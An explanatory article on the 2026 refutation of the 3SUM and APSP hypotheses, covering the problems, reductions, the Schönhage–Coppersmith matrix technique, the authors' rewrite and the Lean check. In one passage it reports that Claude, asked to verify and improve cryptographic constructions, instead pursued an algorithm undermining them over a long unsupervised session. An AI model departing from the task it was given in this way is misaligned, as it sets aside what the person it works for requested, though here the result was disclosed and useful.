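# The published refutation of the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, from a proof by an Anthropic model

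## The problems and the hypotheses about their difficulty

3SUM and All-Pairs Shortest Paths (APSP) are two standard problems in the theory of algorithms. 3SUM involves finding three numbers that sum to zero, and APSP involves finding the shortest distances between all pairs of points in a network. For decades nobody could solve either problem much faster than the textbook method. Computer scientists hypothesized that no much faster method existed for either one, and used these two hypotheses to explain why many other problems were also hard to solve faster. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses on 5 October 2026. It gave an algorithm for 3SUM that takes on the order of n^1.9992 steps instead of n², and one for APSP that takes on the order of n^2.9995 steps instead of n³. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, discovered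 the central algorithm. Josh Alman of Columbia University and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT simplified it, strengthened it and wrote it up.

### Four problems

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers sum to zero. For the list −9, −4, 2, 3, 7 the answer is yes, because −9 + 2 + 7 = 0. If 8 replaces 7, the answer is no. Trying every triple takes about n³/6 checks, but the standard method is faster. It sorts the list, fixes one number x, and starts one pointer at the smallest entry and another at the largest. If x and the two entries at the pointers sum to less than zero, the lower pointer moves up; if they sum to more, the upper pointer moves down. The pointers meet after at most n moves, and x can be any of the n numbers, so the search takes about n² moves. Computer scientists write this as O(n²), meaning at most a constant times n² once n is large.

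The input to APSP is a graph, a set of n points (vertices) joined by connections (edges) that each have a length. The task is to find the shortest distance from every vertex to every other. If the edge from a to b has length 3, the edge from b to c has length 4 and the direct edge from a to c has length 10, then the distance from a to c is 7. Lengths may be negative, as long as no round trip has a negative total, since repeating one that did would shorten the route without limit. The algorithm that Floyd and Warshall published in 1962 takes each vertex in turn as a possible stopover. For each stopover, it checks whether the detour beats the best distance so far for each of the n² pairs, making n³ checks in total.

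APSP can be solved with a variant of matrix multiplication called the (min,+)-product. In an ordinary product of two square tables of numbers A and B, the entry in row i and column j is the sum, over all k, of A[i,k] times B[k,j]. In the (min,+)-product, it is the smallest value of A[i,k] + B[k,j] over all k. For example, let A have the rows (1, 5) and (2, 0), and B the rows (3, 1) and (0, 4). The top-left entry is the smaller of 1 + 3 and 5 + 0, which is 4, and the full result has the rows (4, 2) and (0, 3). If A lists the edge lengths of a graph, with zeros on the diagonal, the product of A with itself gives the lengths of the shortest routes of at most two edges. Squaring again allows four edges, and so on. Ryan Williams notes in *Faster all-pairs shortest paths via circuit complexity* (2014) that researchers have known since the 1970s that the two problems take the same time up to a constant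 factor, which is a closer link than repeated squaring suggests.

In the Exact Triangle problem, every edge of a graph has an integer weight, and the task is to decide whether some triangle has total weight zero. For example, edges of weight 5, −2 and −3 form such a triangle. Checking every triple of the n vertices takes O(n³) time. Vassilevska Williams noted in *Some Open Problems in Fine-Grained Complexity*, a column from around 2018, that a substantially faster algorithm for Exact Triangle would speed up both 3SUM and APSP.

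### What counts as a faster algorithm

The exponent in a running time depends on the machine, because one machine can do in a single step what takes another many. Fine-grained complexity, the branch of theory that studies exact exponents, uses the word RAM, an idealized computer that stores words of O(log n) bits and adds, compares or looks up a word in one step. An integer no larger than a fixed power of n fits into a constant number of words. For real-number inputs, the standard model is the real RAM, which handles a real number in one step but cannot convert it into an integer. Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2022), in *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses*, argued that claims of difficulty are safer for real inputs than for integers. A fast algorithm for reals on a reasonable real RAM also works for integers, while some integer methods, such as hashing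 numbers down to small remainders, fail on reals.

An algorithm is deterministic if it makes no random choices and randomized if it does. A randomized algorithm is called Monte Carlo if it may return a wrong answer with small probability, and Las Vegas if it is always correct but its running time depends on its random choices.

An algorithm is truly subquadratic if it takes O(n^(2−ε)) steps for some fixed ε greater than 0, and truly subcubic if it takes O(n^(3−ε)). A running time of n² divided by log n or log² n does not qualify, because any fixed positive power of n eventually outgrows every power of the logarithm. But for a million numbers, log² n is about 400, while n^0.0008, the factor that separates n^1.9992 from n², is about 1.01. Leaving constants aside, n^0.0008 overtakes log² n only when n has more than 11,000 digits. A truly subquadratic algorithm may therefore save no time in practice,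 but it shows that the exponent 2 can be improved.

The word "truly" is needed because researchers had already used "subquadratic" for algorithms that save only logarithmic factors. In 2008, *Subquadratic Algorithms for 3SUM*, by Baran, Demaine and Pǎtraşcu, gave a Las Vegas algorithm that solves the problem for integers in n²/log² n steps, up to factors of log log n. The original hypothesis for real inputs ruled out any improvement on n², even by a logarithmic factor. Grønlund and Pettie later refuted it with a saving of about (log n)^(2/3), and after further work by Freund, by Gold and Sharir, and by Chan, the saving for reals also reached about log² n, as Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu recount. Researchers weakened the hypothesis to the form with ε.

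Progress on APSP followed a similar course for forty years. Fredman improved on cubic time by a factor of about log^(1/3) n in 1975, and a series of papers raised this to log² n by 2007, mostly by computing small cases in advance and storing them in tables. In 2014 Williams introduced a different method, which saves a factor of 2 to the power of a constant times √(log n). It expresses the minimum of many sums as a small logical circuit, replaces the circuit with a polynomial that agrees with it with high probability, and evaluates that polynomial on all pairs of inputs by ordinary multiplication of long, thin matrices. The factor saved grows faster than any fixed power of log n but slower than any fixed positive power of n. When log n is 10,000, for instance, log² n is 10^8, 2^√(log n) is about 10^30 and n^0.1 is about 10^301. Williams's improvement was the largest known until October 2026.

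### Reductions and the two hypotheses

Fine-grained complexity has few proofs that a problem is hard, and relies instead on reductions, which solve one problem by calling an algorithm for another. A simple reduction uses APSP to compute the (min,+)-product of two n × n matrices A and B. It builds a graph with three columns of n vertices each. An edge of length A[i,k] runs from vertex i in the first column to vertex k in the second, and an edge of length B[k,j] runs from k to vertex j in the third. Every route from i to j passes through some k, so the shortest distance from i to j is the entry of the product in row i and column j. One call to an APSP algorithm on this graph, which has 3n vertices, therefore computes the whole product.

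Let a(n) and b(n) be the textbook running times of problems A and B. In Vassilevska Williams's general definition, A has a fine-grained reduction to B if for every ε > 0 there are a δ > 0 and an algorithm for A that runs in O(a(n)^(1−δ)) time and calls B on inputs of sizes n₁, …, n_q, where the sum of b(nᵢ)^(1−ε) is at most a(n)^(1−δ). If B can be solved polynomially faster than its textbook time, then so can A. The two textbook times may differ, as in the reduction from 3SUM to Exact Triangle, where they are n² and n³.

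If a problem A reduces to a problem B, then B is hard if A is hard. Equivalently, a fast algorithm for B gives a fast algorithm for A. Researchers used reductions almost entirely in the first sense, to show that many problems are hard if a few well-known ones are. "But reductions are also algorithms", as Alman and Vassilevska Williams put it, and their results for 3SUM and APSP rely on the second sense. A fast algorithm for A does not give one for B, but it removes a reason to think B is hard.

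The two hypotheses were the starting point for a chain of hardness results. In the wording of Vassilevska Williams, the 3SUM hypothesis is that no randomized algorithm solves 3SUM on n integers between −n⁴ and n⁴ in O(n^(2−ε)) time, for any ε > 0. The APSP hypothesis is that no randomized algorithm solves APSP in O(n^(3−ε)) time, for any ε > 0, on graphs with n vertices, no negative cycles and integer weights between −n^c and n^c, for a large enough constant c. Both are stated for the word RAM model. Because they cover every ε > 0, any constant saving in the exponent is a refutation, and a saving of 0.0008 is enough to refute the first. A refutation also does not need a deterministic algorithm, since the hypotheses cover randomized ones.

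William Gasarch, a complexity theorist, drafted an explanation of why people believed the hypotheses around 2024, but it appeared only after they had been refuted, as Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The draft compares them with the belief that P ≠ NP, which means that no efficient algorithm exists for satisfiability (SAT) and the thousands of problems like it. Many people had tried and failed to solve SAT efficiently, and many had tried and failed with 3SUM and APSP. Gasarch called this worth noting but not mathematical evidence. The Cook–Levin theorem gives stronger support for the belief about SAT, because it shows that an efficient algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. 3SUM and APSP have no comparable theorem, though by Gasarch's count each has 15 to 20 problems equivalent to it in difficulty. He regrets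 the lack of such a theorem and doubts that anyone will find one. The third reason for believing the hypotheses was simply opinion.

The equivalent problems added some evidence, because people working on trees, networks or geometry had in effect been attacking the same problem without knowing it. But this was more evidence of the first kind, failed attempts, which could accumulate for decades without ruling out that one clever idea would succeed. By 2014, Williams observed, these failures had already made people pessimistic about truly subcubic APSP.

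Researchers had also proved lower bounds, but only for restricted kinds of algorithms. Kerr proved in 1970 that APSP needs on the order of n³ operations if an algorithm may only add and compare weights in a fixed pattern. Erickson proved a quadratic lower bound for 3SUM algorithms that learn about the numbers only by testing the signs of linear expressions in three of them. Both exponents fall if one counts only comparisons and not the work of choosing them. Fredman showed in the 1970s that about n^2.5 comparisons suffice for APSP, and Kane, Lovett and Moran later showed that O(n log² n) suffice for 3SUM, using tests on up to six numbers at once. The obstacle to lowering the running-time exponents of 3 and 2 was therefore choosing the comparisons quickly, which nobody knew how to do. Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu wrote in 2022 that researchers "do not really know which, if any, of these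 hypotheses actually hold".

After the refutation, Gasarch half-jokingly proposed lowering the bound in the 3SUM hypothesis to n^1.5 and waiting for an AI to beat that too.

### A problem without numbers

3SUM and APSP both reduce to Exact Triangle, which in turn reduces to an unweighted problem called All-Edges Sparse Triangle. The task is to decide, for every edge of a graph with m edges, whether that edge lies in a triangle. Mihai Pătraşcu showed in 2010 that the 3SUM hypothesis implies a lower bound of about m^(4/3) for this problem, and in 2020 Vassilevska Williams and Yinzhan Xu connected it to Exact Triangle and hence to APSP. According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, many came to see it as one of the most reliably hard problems in the field, since two independent hypotheses supported its hardness.

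Triangles can also be found by matrix multiplication. Suppose the vertices are divided into left, middle and right parts, and the question is about the edges between left and right. Let X be a matrix with a row for each left vertex and a column for each middle vertex, where an entry is 1 if the two vertices are adjacent and 0 otherwise. Let Y be the same kind of matrix for the middle and right parts. Each entry of the ordinary product XY then counts the middle vertices adjacent to both a given left vertex and a given right vertex. For example, if the row of X is (1, 0, 1) and the column of Y is (0, 1, 1), the entry is 1, so the edge between the left and right vertices, if there is one, lies in exactly one triangle. An entry is nonzero exactly when the two vertices' sets of middle neighbours overlap, which is why the problem is also called offline Set Disjointness.

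The natural question is therefore how fast matrices can be multiplied. The matrix multiplication exponent, written ω, is the smallest number such that two n by n matrices can be multiplied in about n^ω operations, up to an arbitrarily small increase in the exponent. The schoolbook method gives an exponent of 3. Andreas Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that Volker Strassen reached 2.81 in 1969, that later work lowered this to about 2.371 by 2024, and that many expected the true value to be 2. The true value is 9/4. OpenAI released a proof that 9/4 is attainable on 2 October 2026, and Pass (2026) soon gave an independent, constructive argument in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, with an explicit algorithm for integer matrices. On 24 November OpenAI proved that no algorithm can achieve a smaller exponent.

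Matrix multiplication helps to find triangles in sparse graphs, up to a point. The classical method for a graph with m edges, due to Alon, Yuster and Zwick, picks a threshold Δ. For vertices with at most Δ neighbours, it lists the pairs of neighbours directly, in about mΔ steps. At most 2m/Δ vertices have more neighbours than that, and a matrix product finds the triangles among them in about (m/Δ)^ω steps. Choosing Δ to make the two step counts equal gives a bound of m^(2ω/(ω+1)), which is m^(4/3) for ω = 2 and about m^1.385 for ω = 9/4. The graphs that the reductions produce have n vertices with about √n neighbours each, and so about n^1.5 edges. On these graphs, going through the neighbours of every edge by brute force takes n² steps. The classical bound would also be n² if ω were 2, but at the true value of 9/4 it is about n^2.08, slightly worse than brute force.

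Fast multiplication saves work by computing intermediate products that many entries of the result share, so it saves little or nothing when only a few entries are needed, as with these graphs. Strassen's scheme for two 2 by 2 matrices computes all four entries with seven multiplications, where the direct method uses eight. But the top-left entry alone requires four of those seven, while the direct method computes it with two. Partly for this reason, algorithm designers mostly treated fast multiplication as a black box. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*, point out that few earlier attempts to modify its internal steps had succeeded.

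There were two options for computing w chosen entries of the product of an n by d matrix and a d by n matrix. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) compares them. Computing each entry separately takes wd multiplications, while writing out the full product takes at least n² steps by any method. If n is a million, d is 100 and one entry in ten is wanted, the first option takes 10^13 multiplications and the second has 10^12 entries to fill in. No known method improved on the smaller of wd and n² by a power of n.

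## What the model supplied and what the authors changed

In 2026, Claude found a better method while working on a question about cryptography. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe how this happened in a methodology section at the end of their paper, which has become known as the write-up. An Anthropic employee was using an internal research version of Claude to investigate open problems in the theory of cryptography. One of them concerned constructions based on Zero-k-Clique, the problem of finding k vertices in a weighted graph such that the weights of all the edges between them sum to zero. For k = 3, this is Exact Triangle. The constructions rely on Zero-k-Clique being hard on average, meaning on randomly generated graphs.

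The employee asked Claude to verify and improve these constructions, but Claude instead developed an algorithm that undermines the assumption behind them. It worked out the algorithm first for random inputs and then for all inputs. The 3SUM and APSP hypotheses concern the worst case, so the second step is the one that matters for them. The session ran to 16 million output tokens, or something like ten million words, with no human input along the way. This account must originally come from Anthropic, since one of its employees ran the session and the authors joined only later.

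Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September 2026 under a confidentiality agreement. It offered them compensation and access to the public version of Claude, which they received. Both were experts in fine-grained complexity and matrix multiplication, the two fields the proof combines, and Alman had co-written one of the two earlier papers the write-up cites on the cryptographic constructions. Others with similar expertise heard nothing from the company, and some resented this. The two authors did the work as individuals, not for Columbia or MIT. They posted the write-up on 5 October, at most five weeks after they saw the algorithm.

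The authors state on the paper's first page that they did not come up with the proof. Gasarch, writing on Computational Complexity, also credited both algorithms to Anthropic and called the paper a "writeup". The authors also used Claude throughout the project for writing, making figures and checking mathematical details, so they changed the model's proof with some help from another version of the model. They "take full responsibility" for everything in the paper, including whatever Claude helped to write.

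### The proof that the authors received

The algorithm that Anthropic shared is essentially the one in the second section of the write-up, with a different presentation and different numerical parameters. It computes chosen entries of the product of an N by D matrix and a D by N matrix, where D is much smaller than N. Much of the technique is old. Strassen introduced the recursive approach in 1969, Schönhage published the identity at its core in 1981, and Coppersmith used that identity in 1982 to build a method for multiplying long, thin matrices. The new idea is to carry out only the branches of the recursion needed for the chosen entries, and the main task of the proof is to show that there are few enough of these branches.

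The model also supplied a reduction from Exact Triangle to this matrix problem. Together with the known reductions from 3SUM and APSP, this was enough to refute both hypotheses.

The authors do not mention any release of the model's own text. Unless Anthropic publishes it, outsiders cannot compare the two versions and have to rely on the authors' description of the original. That description is specific, crediting the central idea to the model and listing a fair number of faults in how it wrote the idea up.

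### The changes

Some of the faults concerned attribution. The model had devised parts of the proof that it could have cited, and the authors replaced these with citations. The reduction from Exact Triangle appears to be one example. The authors left out the model's version and used known reductions to All-Edges Sparse Triangle, which they say are sufficient and "strengthen the connection" to that problem. A reader of the original could easily have taken the reduction for part of the discovery. The change leaves the theorem as it was but makes clear that the discovery is the matrix algorithm, and that the reductions connecting it to 3SUM and APSP were other people's work from years before.

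The model had also omitted many references, which the authors tried to supply. The omissions do not affect the result either, because a proof can be correct without its references. A citation shows that an idea appeared in an earlier paper, but not that the model took it from there.

The authors also made the proof easier to read by removing algebraic language that the argument did not need. The write-up avoids tensors, the three-dimensional arrays of numbers that specialists usually use to describe methods of matrix multiplication. In that language, the main property of a method is its rank, the number of multiplications it uses, which is seven for Strassen's scheme. But an algorithm for a few chosen entries depends on which of the seven each entry requires, and the rank does not show this. The authors therefore write the products out in full, partly for readers who have never met tensors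 and partly because the argument is about details that tensor language tends to hide.

They also found the model's proof unreadable for non-experts. The write-up therefore explains the work of Strassen, Schönhage and Coppersmith from the beginning before introducing the new idea, and some of its numbers were chosen for simplicity, as in the requirement that N be at least D^18. These changes let more people judge the proof for themselves but don't affect whether it is correct.

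Only two of the changes produced stronger theorems. In one, the authors made the model's randomized algorithm deterministic. The randomized version was already enough to refute the hypotheses. The algorithms for 3SUM and APSP no longer need random choices, but some of the algorithms that follow from them still do. For example, the write-up's new algorithm for 0/1 Knapsack, the problem of packing the most valuable selection of items into a limited capacity, is still randomized.

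The authors' larger addition is a version for requests that arrive one at a time. The original algorithm has to know all the wanted entries in advance. The authors turned it into a data structure that prepares the two matrices once and can then compute any single entry on request. This solves the online form of Set Disjointness, which may be harder than the offline form. It also covers the original problem, because one can request the wanted entries in turn. The authors also showed that the data structure refutes the hinted OMv conjectures, three conjectures from 2019 about how fast one can multiply a matrix by a vector after receiving a hint about the vector.

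The exponents in the write-up also depend on this addition. The simpler algorithm in its second section cuts the work by a factor of about D^0.056, while the data structure version cuts it by about D^0.063. With D as large as the condition on N allows, the published reductions turn these savings into 3SUM algorithms that take about n^1.99923 and n^1.99913 steps, respectively. The authors round the second exponent up to 1.9992. The difference is negligible, but the familiar figure of 1.9992 comes from the write-up, and the model's proof, which used other parameters, may not have contained it.

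None of the changes the authors describe corrected a mathematical error. Without these changes, the proof would still have refuted the hypotheses, but few people could have read it, and it would have given little indication of which ideas came from earlier work.

### Faster algorithms that the authors left out

During the project, the authors and Claude also produced algorithms with slightly better exponents. Alman and Vassilevska Williams left these out because they were significantly more complicated, and the aim was to present the new method as simply as possible.

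A footnote describes two further improvements that would take little extra work. The published proof for APSP goes through the yes-or-no version of Exact Triangle and keeps only a third of the saving achieved there. Using the version that answers for every edge would keep all of it and lower the APSP exponent from 2.99942 to about 2.9983. The published proof for 3SUM keeps a quarter of the saving from the matrix algorithm. A known direct reduction would keep all of that saving and lower the exponent to about 1.9965, but the reduction is randomized.

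Leaving out such gains matters little, because the hypotheses are refuted either way and the constant factors in these algorithms are so large that a change in the third decimal place of an exponent would not make them usable. "Substantially better improvements than these would be more exciting", the authors remark. But the omission makes the published exponents a poor guide to the best that the method can achieve.

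### The formal check

After the authors had finished writing, Anthropic used an internal research model to certify the main results in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program at the core of Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions and axioms by fixed rules. These rules are the same whoever wrote the proof, so having an Anthropic model write the Lean code does not weaken the check.

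A formal proof cannot rely on a citation to a paper. Every result it uses must also be proved in Lean, and Mathlib, the main shared library of such proofs, covers a small fraction of mathematics. This can add a great deal of work. Anthropic reports that when Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive integers for n greater than 2, it had to prove about 30,000 theorems along the way, in 13 million lines of code. The formalization for 3SUM and APSP likewise includes all the lemmas and earlier results on which the main theorems rely. Replacing the model's reinvented parts with citations shortened the paper, but the Lean version still needed proofs of the cited results.

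The formalized theorems are these:

- Exact Triangle in O(n^2.9983) time.
- 3SUM in O(n^1.9992) time.
- APSP and the (min,+)-product in O(n^2.99942) time, slightly better than the n^2.9995 in the abstract.
- Zero-k-Clique in O(n^(k − 0.0017⌊k/3⌋)) time for every k from 3 upwards, where ⌊k/3⌋ is k/3 rounded down. This is the problem with which Claude's session began.

The list does not include the refutation of the hinted OMv conjectures or the results for real-number inputs, so readers depend on the written proofs for these. The check also applies to the authors' version, not the text that Anthropic first sent them, although the central algorithm is essentially the same in both.

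For the theorems on the list, the check rules out a gap or a mistaken step in the formal proof, but it cannot confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the English one. A theorem about running time needs a definition of a machine and of a step, and the wrong definition can make a hard problem easy. For instance, if the formal machine could multiply integers of any length in a single step, one could encode a whole list of numbers as one very large integer and test all triples at once with a few multiplications, so a fast algorithm for 3SUM would be no achievement. Somebody therefore has to compare the definitions with the paper. This is far less work than checking the proof, and anyone who knows Lean can do it, since the write-up and the Lean code are both public.

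Lean guarantees the formal proof, but people or models must check separately that the formal theorem matches the printed one. The two can differ, as another result from October 2026 shows. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), according to which the satisfiability problem 3-SAT requires time exponential in the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that AI models compared Anthropic's Lean proof with the printed one.

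Lean also doesn't check novelty or attribution. It does not search the literature, so it accepts rediscovered theorems as well as new ones, and it would have accepted the model's proof with every reference missing. Nor does a Lean check show that humans understand a proof. Anthropic's paper on ETH, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), comes with a Lean formalization, yet its page in the repository Hexagon labels it as primarily AI-generated text of which humans understand "some parts". Mathematicians can be certain that such a theorem is true and still have little idea why. For 3SUM and APSP, the two authors dealt with this problem by rewriting the proof, which they finished before the formal check began.

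### Other expositions

Other accounts of the proof began to appear within about a week. An early one, report 2026/247 of the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, an online archive for research in the field, was also prepared with AI assistance. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had started from a confidential text that they could discuss with almost nobody else, but anyone writing after 5 October could simplify or argue with a public paper that included references.

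The write-up keeps the model's central algorithm but reworks the parts around it. Karingula and Lovett have since published a simplified proof, and Chan, Itakura and colleagues have published one that does not use matrix multiplication. Their proof also refutes the k-SUM hypothesis (the analogue of the 3SUM hypothesis for k numbers) for odd k. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had been unable to improve on the known algorithms for any k above 3.

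## Many matrix products from ten multiplications

Claude's algorithm modifies Don Coppersmith's 1982 method for long, thin matrices, which combines Strassen's recursion with an identity due to Arnold Schönhage.

### Strassen's recursion

Strassen's scheme for two 2 by 2 matrices A and B forms seven products, each multiplying a combination of entries of A by a combination of entries of B. Two of them are S₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and S₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂. Their sum is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is the top-right entry of AB. S₅ also enters the top-left entry, with a minus sign, and sharing products in this way saves the eighth multiplication.

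The scheme never swaps the order of two factors, so it still works if the entries are themselves matrices. To multiply two N by N matrices, the algorithm cuts each into four blocks, applies the scheme to the blocks, and computes the seven block products in the same way, until the blocks are single numbers. If N = 2^L, the recursion tree has L levels and 7^L leaves, or about N^2.81, each a multiplication of two numbers. For N = 1,024, this means about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion.

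On the way down the tree, the algorithm adds and subtracts blocks to prepare the two numbers for each leaf. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call this the encoding. On the way back up, in the decoding, it combines the results into the entries of AB. There are 7^k nodes at depth k, each handling blocks of 4^(L−k) numbers, so most of the additions happen near the bottom, and additions increase the total number of operations only by a constant factor. The algorithm encodes A and B independently.

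### Schönhage's identity

Coppersmith kept the recursion but replaced the seven multiplications with Schönhage's ten, which compute an outer product and an unrelated inner product at once. The outer product of (x₁, x₂, x₃) and (y₁, y₂, y₃) consists of the nine numbers xᵢyⱼ. The inner product is p₁₁q₁₁ + p₁₂q₁₂ + p₂₁q₂₁ + p₂₂q₂₂. Computing the two separately takes nine and four multiplications, thirteen in all.

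The table lists Schönhage's ten products and their values for x = (1, 2, 3), y = (1, 1, 2), (p₁₁, p₁₂, p₂₁, p₂₂) = (1, 2, 3, 4) and (q₁₁, q₁₂, q₂₁, q₂₂) = (1, 0, 2, 1). The last column gives the true entries of the outer product.

| Term | Product | Value | xᵢyⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁₁ | (x₁ + p₁₁)(y₁ + q₁₁) | 4 | 1 |
| P₁₂ | (x₁ + p₁₂)(y₂ + q₁₂) | 3 | 1 |
| P₁₃ | x₁(y₃ − q₁₁ − q₁₂) | 1 | 2 |
| P₂₁ | (x₂ + p₂₁)(y₁ + q₂₁) | 15 | 2 |
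| P₂₂ | (x₂ + p₂₂)(y₂ + q₂₂) | 12 | 2 |
| P₂₃ | x₂(y₃ − q₂₁ − q₂₂) | −2 | 4 |
| P₃₁ | (x₃ − p₁₁ − p₂₁)y₁ | −1 | 3 |
| P₃₂ | (x₃ − p₁₂ − p₂₂)y₂ | −3 | 3 |
| P₃₃ | x₃y₃ | 6 | 6 |
| P₀ | −(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) | −24 | – |

There are ten outputs. The output zᵢⱼ is the product Pᵢⱼ, and the output z₀ is the sum of all ten products. In the example, z₀ is 35 − 24 = 11, the correct value of the inner product 1·1 + 2·0 + 3·2 + 4·1.

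This works for any numbers. Multiplying out the first nine products and adding them gives terms xᵢyⱼ that sum to (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃), which P₀ cancels. The terms that mix an x with a q cancel within each row. For example, the x₁ terms are x₁q₁₁ + x₁q₁₂ − x₁(q₁₁ + q₁₂) = 0. The terms that mix a p with a y cancel in the same way within each column. Only the four terms pᵢⱼqᵢⱼ remain.

The outputs for the outer product are mostly wrong. For example, P₁₁ equals x₁y₁ + x₁q₁₁ + p₁₁y₁ + p₁₁q₁₁, which contains three unwanted terms. A single use of the identity therefore does not compute both results with ten multiplications. But the errors affect only the outputs zᵢⱼ, and every error term contains at least one p or q, which is enough for a recursion to remove them.

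### Several levels

If the x's, y's, p's and q's are arrays of numbers, each of the ten multiplications can be carried out by using the identity again. Choosing the inner product at the first level and the outer product at the second makes each p a column of three numbers and each q a row of three. The result is a sum of four outer products, which is the product of a 3 by 4 matrix and a 4 by 3 matrix. Choosing the outer product first and the inner product second gives another matrix product of the same shape, with separate inputs.

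With L levels there are 2^L such choices, each giving one matrix product. Each outer level triples the number of rows and columns of the result, and each inner level multiplies the number of terms in every entry by four. A choice with m inner levels therefore gives the product of a 3^(L−m) by 4^m matrix and a 4^m by 3^(L−m) matrix. The algorithm fixes m, uses only the (L choose m) choices with exactly m inner levels, and sets the inputs of all the other products to zero.

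These zeros remove the errors. Every input number has an address, a string of L symbols, each an x or a p on the left side and a y or a q on the right. The nonzero inputs have exactly m p's in their addresses on the left side and exactly m q's on the right. Consider an output whose address has z₀ at m levels and some zᵢⱼ at the others. At a z₀ level only pairs of a p and a q contribute, so the left input must have its m p's, and the right input its m q's, at those m levels. An error term would need another p or q at one of the remaining levels, so none can occur.

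Errors still occur, but only in outputs with fewer than m z₀'s, which the algorithm never reads. Outputs with more than m z₀'s are zero.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams illustrate the addresses with L = 6 and m = 2. There are 15 ways to choose two levels out of six, so one run computes 15 independent products, each of an 81 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 81 matrix. One output has the address z₁₃ z₀ z₂₁ z₃₃ z₀ z₁₂. The positions of the z₀'s, levels 2 and 5, identify which of the 15 products it belongs to. The first indices of the other symbols give the row, 1-2-3-1, and the second indices give the column, 3-1-3-2.

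Each product has 81² = 6,561 entries, so the run yields 98,415 entries. It uses 10^6 multiplications, one per leaf. Computing the same entries directly takes 16 multiplications each, or 1,574,640 in total.

The advantage grows quickly with the number of levels. The leaves correspond to all strings of L decimal digits, and there are as many useful outputs as strings with exactly m zeros. For a given m, the proportion of such strings is greatest when L is about 10m, since a random digit is zero one time in ten. With m = 2 and L = 20, the proportion is about 28.5 percent, so each entry takes 3.5 multiplications instead of 16. With m = 10 and L = 100, it is about 13 percent, so each entry takes 7.6 multiplications, while the direct method needs 4^10, or more than a million.

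The additions take more time here than in Strassen's algorithm. There are 10^k calls at depth k, each assembling 10^(L−k) outputs, so the decoding takes about 10^L operations at every depth and about L·10^L in total. But L grows only logarithmically with the matrix size, so the exponent stays the same.

### From small products to one large product

3SUM and APSP require one large thin product, XY, where X is an N by D matrix, Y is a D by N matrix and D = 4^m. The algorithm cuts X into blocks of 3^(L−m) consecutive rows and Y into blocks of 3^(L−m) consecutive columns. The product of a row block and a column block is one block of XY, and each such product has the shape that the recursion handles.

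One run can take any (L choose m) of the small products. Alman and Vassilevska Williams arrange them in a square grid, which they call a tile, that pairs a band of neighbouring row blocks with a band of neighbouring column blocks. The left inputs of a tile then depend only on its rows and the right inputs only on its columns, so tiles in the same band can share their encodings.

A square grid does not always use all the available products. In the example with L = 6 and m = 2, a 3 by 3 grid uses nine of the 15. The tile has 243 rows and 243 columns, and the run still takes a million multiplications, slightly more than the 944,784 of the direct method. With L = 20 and m = 2, a 13 by 13 grid uses 169 of the 190 products, and the run takes about 3.9 multiplications per entry, compared with 16 for the direct method. But such a tile has 13·3^18 rows, about five billion, and as many columns, with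 an inner dimension D of only 16, and no ordinary computation involves matrices of this shape.

Tiling also limits how large D can be relative to N. When L = 10m, each small product has 3^(9m) rows and an inner dimension of 4^m, which is the number of rows to the power 0.1402. Arranging the products in a grid increases the number of rows to about 10^(5m) but leaves the inner dimension at 4^m, so the exponent falls to 0.1204. Coppersmith's method, built from the same identity, reaches N^0.1402. It also enlarges the inner dimension, but each entry of the large product is then a combination of many outputs.

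Alman and Vassilevska Williams accept the lower limit because tiling makes each entry of XY a single output of a single run. They can then tell exactly which leaves an entry depends on, and skip those that no wanted entry depends on.

The loss in the exponent does not matter for their purpose, since D may be any fixed positive power of N. Better methods for computing the whole product already existed. Coppersmith's 1982 paper contains another algorithm, which reaches D = N^0.172 in N² steps up to logarithmic factors, and Williams used it in the 2014 algorithm for APSP. Later work raised the limit to N^0.321 in N^(2+o(1)) steps, meaning N² up to factors smaller than any fixed power of N. But all of these methods write out the whole product, so each takes at least N² steps.

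### Why the write-up avoids tensor language

The write-up avoids the language of tensors, in which Schönhage's two tasks form a three-dimensional table indexed by 7 left inputs, 7 right inputs and 10 outputs. An entry is 1 if the product of its left and right inputs belongs in its output, and 0 otherwise. The rank of such a table, or tensor, is the number of multiplications needed to compute the outputs exactly. Its border rank, which can be lower, is the number needed to compute them to any desired accuracy.

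Schönhage stated the identity as a result about border rank, with every p and every q multiplied by a quantity t. The product P₁₁ becomes (x₁ + t·p₁₁)(y₁ + t·q₁₁), which is 1 + 2t + t² in the numerical example. As t tends to zero, this approaches the correct value, x₁y₁ = 1. The sum of all ten products becomes t² times the inner product, and dividing by t² gives 11 exactly. Ten multiplications therefore compute both results to any desired accuracy.

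Strassen conjectured in 1973 that doing two tasks with no variables in common never takes fewer multiplications together than separately. Schönhage's identity refuted the border rank version of this conjecture.

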